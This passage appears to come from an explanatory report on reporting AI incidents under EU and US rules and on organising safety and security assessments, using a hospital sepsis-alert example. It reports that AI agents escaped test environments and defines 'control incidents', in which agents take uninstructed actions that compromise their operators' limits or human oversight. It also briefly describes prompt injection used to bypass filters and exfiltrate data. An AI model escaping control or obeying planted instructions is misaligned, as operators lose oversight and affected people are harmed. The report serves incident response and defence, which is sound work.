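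The duty to report infrastructure disruption applies only when the disruption is irreversible. Suppose an AI system cuts power to 100,000 homes for two days. If nobody is hurt and engineers restore the supply without replacing scarce equipment, the disruption may not qualify, even though a power company might have to report it under NIS2. Contaminated water would qualify more easily, because the Commission gives contamination as an example of irreversible disruption.

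The rules also cover loan models only partly. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes. But the Commission's draft limits reporting to significant, large-scale interference with fundamental rights, and gives the example of a model that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The case of the 300 good borrowers would probably not be reportable unless they belonged to such a group. The Act also exempts fraud-detection models from the high-risk category for creditworthiness.

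For high-risk AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, since EU device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries. In the US, device manufacturers have 30 days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. They have five working days if the event requires urgent action to prevent substantial harm. A hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, so the manufacturer may never learn of it.

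#### Accidents and attacks in the same article

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems both to cope with errors and faults and to resist people who try to alter their behaviour, for example by poisoning training data or designing inputs to fool the model.

The Act can still separate safety from security in awkward places. AI that acts as a safety component in a water supply is high-risk, but a component used only for cybersecurity does not count as a safety component. If a water company's intrusion-detection AI fails, intruders could change the chlorine dose and make customers ill, just as a failure of the dosing system could. Assessors should therefore not assume that an AI system is harmless because the Act does not class it as high-risk.

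Article 73 also requires developers to investigate an incident promptly, but until they have told the authorities, they cannot change the system in a way that might hide the cause. The Commission's draft lists software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files among the changes to consider. A security team that wants to install a patch and restart within the hour should therefore check with its lawyers and copy the logs first.

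#### When the AI Act's duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules. The obligations for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The obligations for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

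Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from those obligations. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the Commission's guidance on it to apply from August 2, 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply. The postponed rules include a deployer's duty to immediately inform the developer and the authorities of a serious incident. NIS2 and DORA don't depend on these dates, so a hospital or bank may have to report an AI failure now even if the AI Act doesn't yet require it.

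### US guidance on "super intelligence" incidents

In October 2026, NIST (the US standards institute), NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice on AI agents that do things nobody told them to do. It uses the government's term "super intelligence" and is mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers.

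The document followed a summer in which agents from several companies escaped from test environments. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. A duty to report would not help with escapes that nobody noticed.

The agencies set out ten practices, including limiting an agent's access. In the last three, which cover reporting, they tell companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and inform the public. Companies should also set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them, which would help an organisation that finds someone else's agent in its systems.

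The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies treat actions that obey a prompt injection as instructed, so a prompt injection cannot be the main cause of a control incident.

In the agencies' terms, a control incident starts with the AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a computer system or its data, so one event can be both. If the hospital agent emailed the patient list to an outside address because it obeyed a planted instruction, the hospital has had a cybersecurity incident. If the agent misread an ordinary letter and broke its limits, the hospital may have had a control incident as well.

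A hospital can't apply this distinction until it knows why the agent acted, which may take weeks. It would be better to record a "possible control incident" on the first day and correct the entry later. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not. Recording near-misses lets a deployer learn from them before anyone is hurt.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is broader and includes attacks on AI, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. More than 400 people attended the workshop in May, and NIST concluded that the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still needed to be clarified. Earlier NIST slides list operational failures in critical infrastructure as a kind of malfunction, but one of NIST's first two planned workstreams was on responding to attacks on AI.

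### One incident, two reports or none

Suppose the threshold of a US hospital's sepsis alert rises from 14 to 37 on a Friday night. On Monday a nurse notices that the alerts have almost stopped. According to the log, the change came from an administrator's account, but the administrator does not remember making it. A patient has died of sepsis without an alert.

If the alert is legally a medical device, the hospital has ten working days to report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer. The manufacturer must then file its own report. The security team also suspects a stolen login, which the hospital might have to report to CISA within 72 hours once CIRCIA is in force. A European hospital might have to send a warning under NIS2 within 24 hours, while the manufacturer would report the death under device law.

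The FDA would receive a report about an alert that didn't go off, and CISA would receive one about a stolen login. If neither report mentioned the other, FDA investigators could look for a software fault while CISA didn't know anyone had died. Someone who later counted AI failures might count the same incident twice, as an accident and as an attack.

Suppose the threshold changes in the same way, but the nurses recognise every case of sepsis in time. Nobody has died or suffered a serious injury, so the hospital does not have to report to the FDA. No patient data have leaked, so the privacy rule doesn't apply either. CISA cannot yet require a report from a hospital. The manufacturer might have to report a dangerous malfunction, but only if it heard about the change, and it could argue that the software worked as configured. In Europe, the hospital might decide that the disruption was too small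 to report under NIS2.

The alert might also not legally be a device, because Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. In that case, the hospital might not have to file a device report, even for the death.

Without a report, nobody would warn other hospitals. If an intruder had changed the threshold, they could be doing the same elsewhere, and if an employee had copied the number from Emory, others might make the same mistake.

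The hospital could reduce both problems by keeping one factual record of the time of the change, the account, the patients affected and the evidence it had preserved. The device-safety officer and the security chief would each write their report from this record, mark the cause as unknown and mention the other's report. They could also report the harmless version voluntarily, since the FDA and CISA accept voluntary reports, but CISA's new form may suit it badly. Mascellino reports that the form has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and a mistaken setting doesn't fit easily under any of these.

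### Who pays when the cause is disputed

The cause of a failure can also decide who pays. As the first section explained, a US developer whose users bypassed sound guardrails may escape liability because the attack breaks the causal link. Qi and colleagues add that developers can point to the lack of any settled industry practice for defending language models, which makes it hard to prove that a company fell below the expected standard. A developer therefore has a reason to call a failure an attack, while a deployer accused of weak passwords has a reason to blame a fault in the model.

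The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, removes some of this incentive. It treats software as a product, and courts will consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product is defective. If a defect and a third party's act together cause an injury, the third party's role does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. If a hacker exploited a defective scan reader, the outcome could be quite different from the one in the US.

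Deployers can be liable too, for example if they ignored alarms or left a default password in place. A hospital's contract with its supplier should therefore specify who keeps the logs, for how long, and how quickly each must tell the other about a suspected failure. Under NIS2, the hospital's 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when it becomes aware of a significant incident. If the supplier waited two weeks to tell the hospital, the hospital would not be in breach, but patients would be exposed for two weeks longer.

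### Four ways to organise the work

#### One combined taxonomy

Cisco published a single framework for AI safety and security in December 2025. One part lists 19 objectives attackers may have, along with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. For example, direct prompt injection is one technique for achieving the objective "goal hijacking". Another part lists 25 categories of harmful content that users might enter or a system might produce.

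Cisco argues for assessing safety and security together because attackers combine the two. An attacker might use one prompt injection both to get past a content filter and to steal training data. If one team tests the filter and another protects the data, neither may test the whole attack. A shared vocabulary should help, and the lists are detailed enough for testers to turn into a plan.

The framework is much weaker on accidents. Cisco defines AI safety broadly, to include reliability and fairness, but most of the framework describes what attackers want and how they get it. It has no obvious place for a sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases without any attacker, or for the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars. Cisco compares its framework with others on seven dimensions, including content safety and supply chains, and rates its own "yes" on all seven, but none covers accidental errors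 such as drift. A hospital could use the framework to plan attack tests, but would need another method for clinical failures.

#### Safety as the umbrella

An organisation can instead make safety the overall aim and treat attacks as one cause of harm. The AI Act does something like this by including cybersecurity in its requirements for high-risk products. This keeps attention on the patient or customer, so a security team has to explain who would be hurt if its controls failed.

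The danger is that people who hear "safety" think only of accidents, as US device makers seem to have done. Qi and colleagues also warn that an organisation focused on safety may overlook how a strong adversary could exploit its system. A hospital that chose this structure would need to explicitly require a threat model.

#### Security as the umbrella

Security departments often have staff on call at night, practised response plans and contacts at the relevant agencies. It therefore makes sense for them to handle AI failures that need immediate action, such as an agent that is still sending emails at 3 a.m. They can also help meet the short deadlines in NIS2 and DORA.

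But a security department may close a case when it finds no intruder and no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under that rule, it would close the case of the loan model that refused 300 good borrowers. Qi and colleagues describe a related bias, in which an organisation focused mainly on strong defences neglects cheap measures because a determined attacker could bypass them. A warning that makes a nurse confirm an unusual dose could prevent many honest mistakes, even though it would not stop an intruder.

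#### Separate teams with a shared register

The two teams can also stay separate and share one risk register, a list of what could go wrong and who is dealing with it. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft written for NIST, recommends something similar for technology risks in general, with registers from individual systems feeding into one risk profile for the whole organisation. For the sepsis alert, an entry might look like this:

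| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient develops sepsis and nobody on the ward is warned in time |
| Accidental cause | An employee copies another hospital's threshold |
| Deliberate cause | An intruder raises the threshold with a stolen login |
| Controls | A second person approves each change, and staff check the number of alerts every day |
| Assessors | The device-safety officer for accidents, the security chief for attacks |
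| Owner | The chief medical officer |
| Possible reports | FDA after a death or serious injury; CISA once CIRCIA is in force |
| Reassess when | The model or the patients change, or attacks get cheaper |

This seems the best choice for most hospitals, banks and utilities. It keeps the specialists' different methods and fits laws that will keep requiring separate reports. It also works before anyone knows the cause. A small clinic might have only one person for both jobs, but that person could still fill in both causes.

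The teams should write their lists for the register separately, so that the more confident team doesn't set the agenda, and then meet to compare them. They should also meet after an incident, because a register that hasn't been reviewed since launch won't help them decide whether to restart the system.

### Objections to assessing both together

#### It costs too much

CU Times (2026) reports that participants in a September 2025 GAO industry panel thought overlapping federal rules took time and resources away from actual security. GAO has also warned that companies may have to undergo several audits of different scope and depth to satisfy different regulations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A joint AI assessment could add another audit.

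Whether a combined assessment saves money depends largely on how much staff time its meetings take. Suppose the safety and security teams each spend 20 working days assessing a system, and eight of those days go on the same tasks, such as drawing the system's boundary and interviewing the same nurses. If they do these tasks once, the total falls from 40 days to 32. Two one-day workshops for four people would use up all eight days saved, and a single one-day workshop for 14 people would take 14 days.

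An organisation should therefore save the full process for systems that could seriously hurt someone or lose a lot of money. For a tool that suggests titles for internal slides, a page with one question about accidents and one about attacks is enough.

#### It duplicates existing work

A bank may already have model validators, fraud investigators and a security team. The register should point to their existing work so that another group doesn't repeat their tests. If validators have measured a fraud model's accuracy, there is no need to measure it again, but someone should still ask whether criminals could exploit the kinds of payments it misses.

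Duplicate reports are harder to avoid because the law requires them. In September 2026 the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A small precedent already exists in the power sector, where companies can use the Department of Energy's outage form to submit their CIP-008-6 reports, according to Ampyx Cyber. One form can therefore serve two sets of rules even if their triggers differ.

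#### Nobody is clearly responsible

If two teams share a risk, each may assume that the other is dealing with it. This is a serious objection to a joint committee that makes all its decisions together. The register avoids the problem only if each entry has one named owner with the authority to pay for controls and switch the system off. The assessors advise the owner, who makes the decision and has to explain it afterwards.

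The October guidance on AI developers is similar. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. A hospital technician should not have to decide alone whether to put a suspect AI agent back into service.

#### A shared list helps attackers

A register of every weakness in a water plant would be valuable to an intruder. The nuclear industry had a similar reason for keeping security information separate. Ampyx Cyber suggests that some utilities disclose only what they must, partly because they worry about where the details will end up.

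The safety and security teams can share what the hazard is and who is responsible for managing it without sharing instructions for an attack. An engineer needs to know that someone could falsify the chlorine reading and that a separate sensor would catch it, but not the password that the security testers guessed. Attack details like that can stay in a restricted file, as long as at least one person on the safety team can read it and check that the proposed control works.

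#### There is little proof that it finds more

There is little direct evidence that assessing safety and security together works better than assessing them separately. Cisco explains why it combined the two subjects but does not show that its framework finds more problems than separate ones would. The MIT power plant study found a dangerous weakness but had no comparison group. The history of US medical devices suggests that leaving out security is a mistake, but it is weaker evidence that safety and security teams should work together, because manufacturers could have fixed the omission with a separate security assessment.

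A large hospital group or a regulator could test the claim fairly cheaply. It could take 12 similar AI systems that both teams had already assessed separately and choose six at random for a joint review. The other six would get a second separate review that took as many working days as the joint one, because any second look is likely to find something. It could then count the new serious hazards found in each group and the controls that changed as a result. A trial of 12 systems would detect only a large difference, but a small one might not justify the extra meetings.
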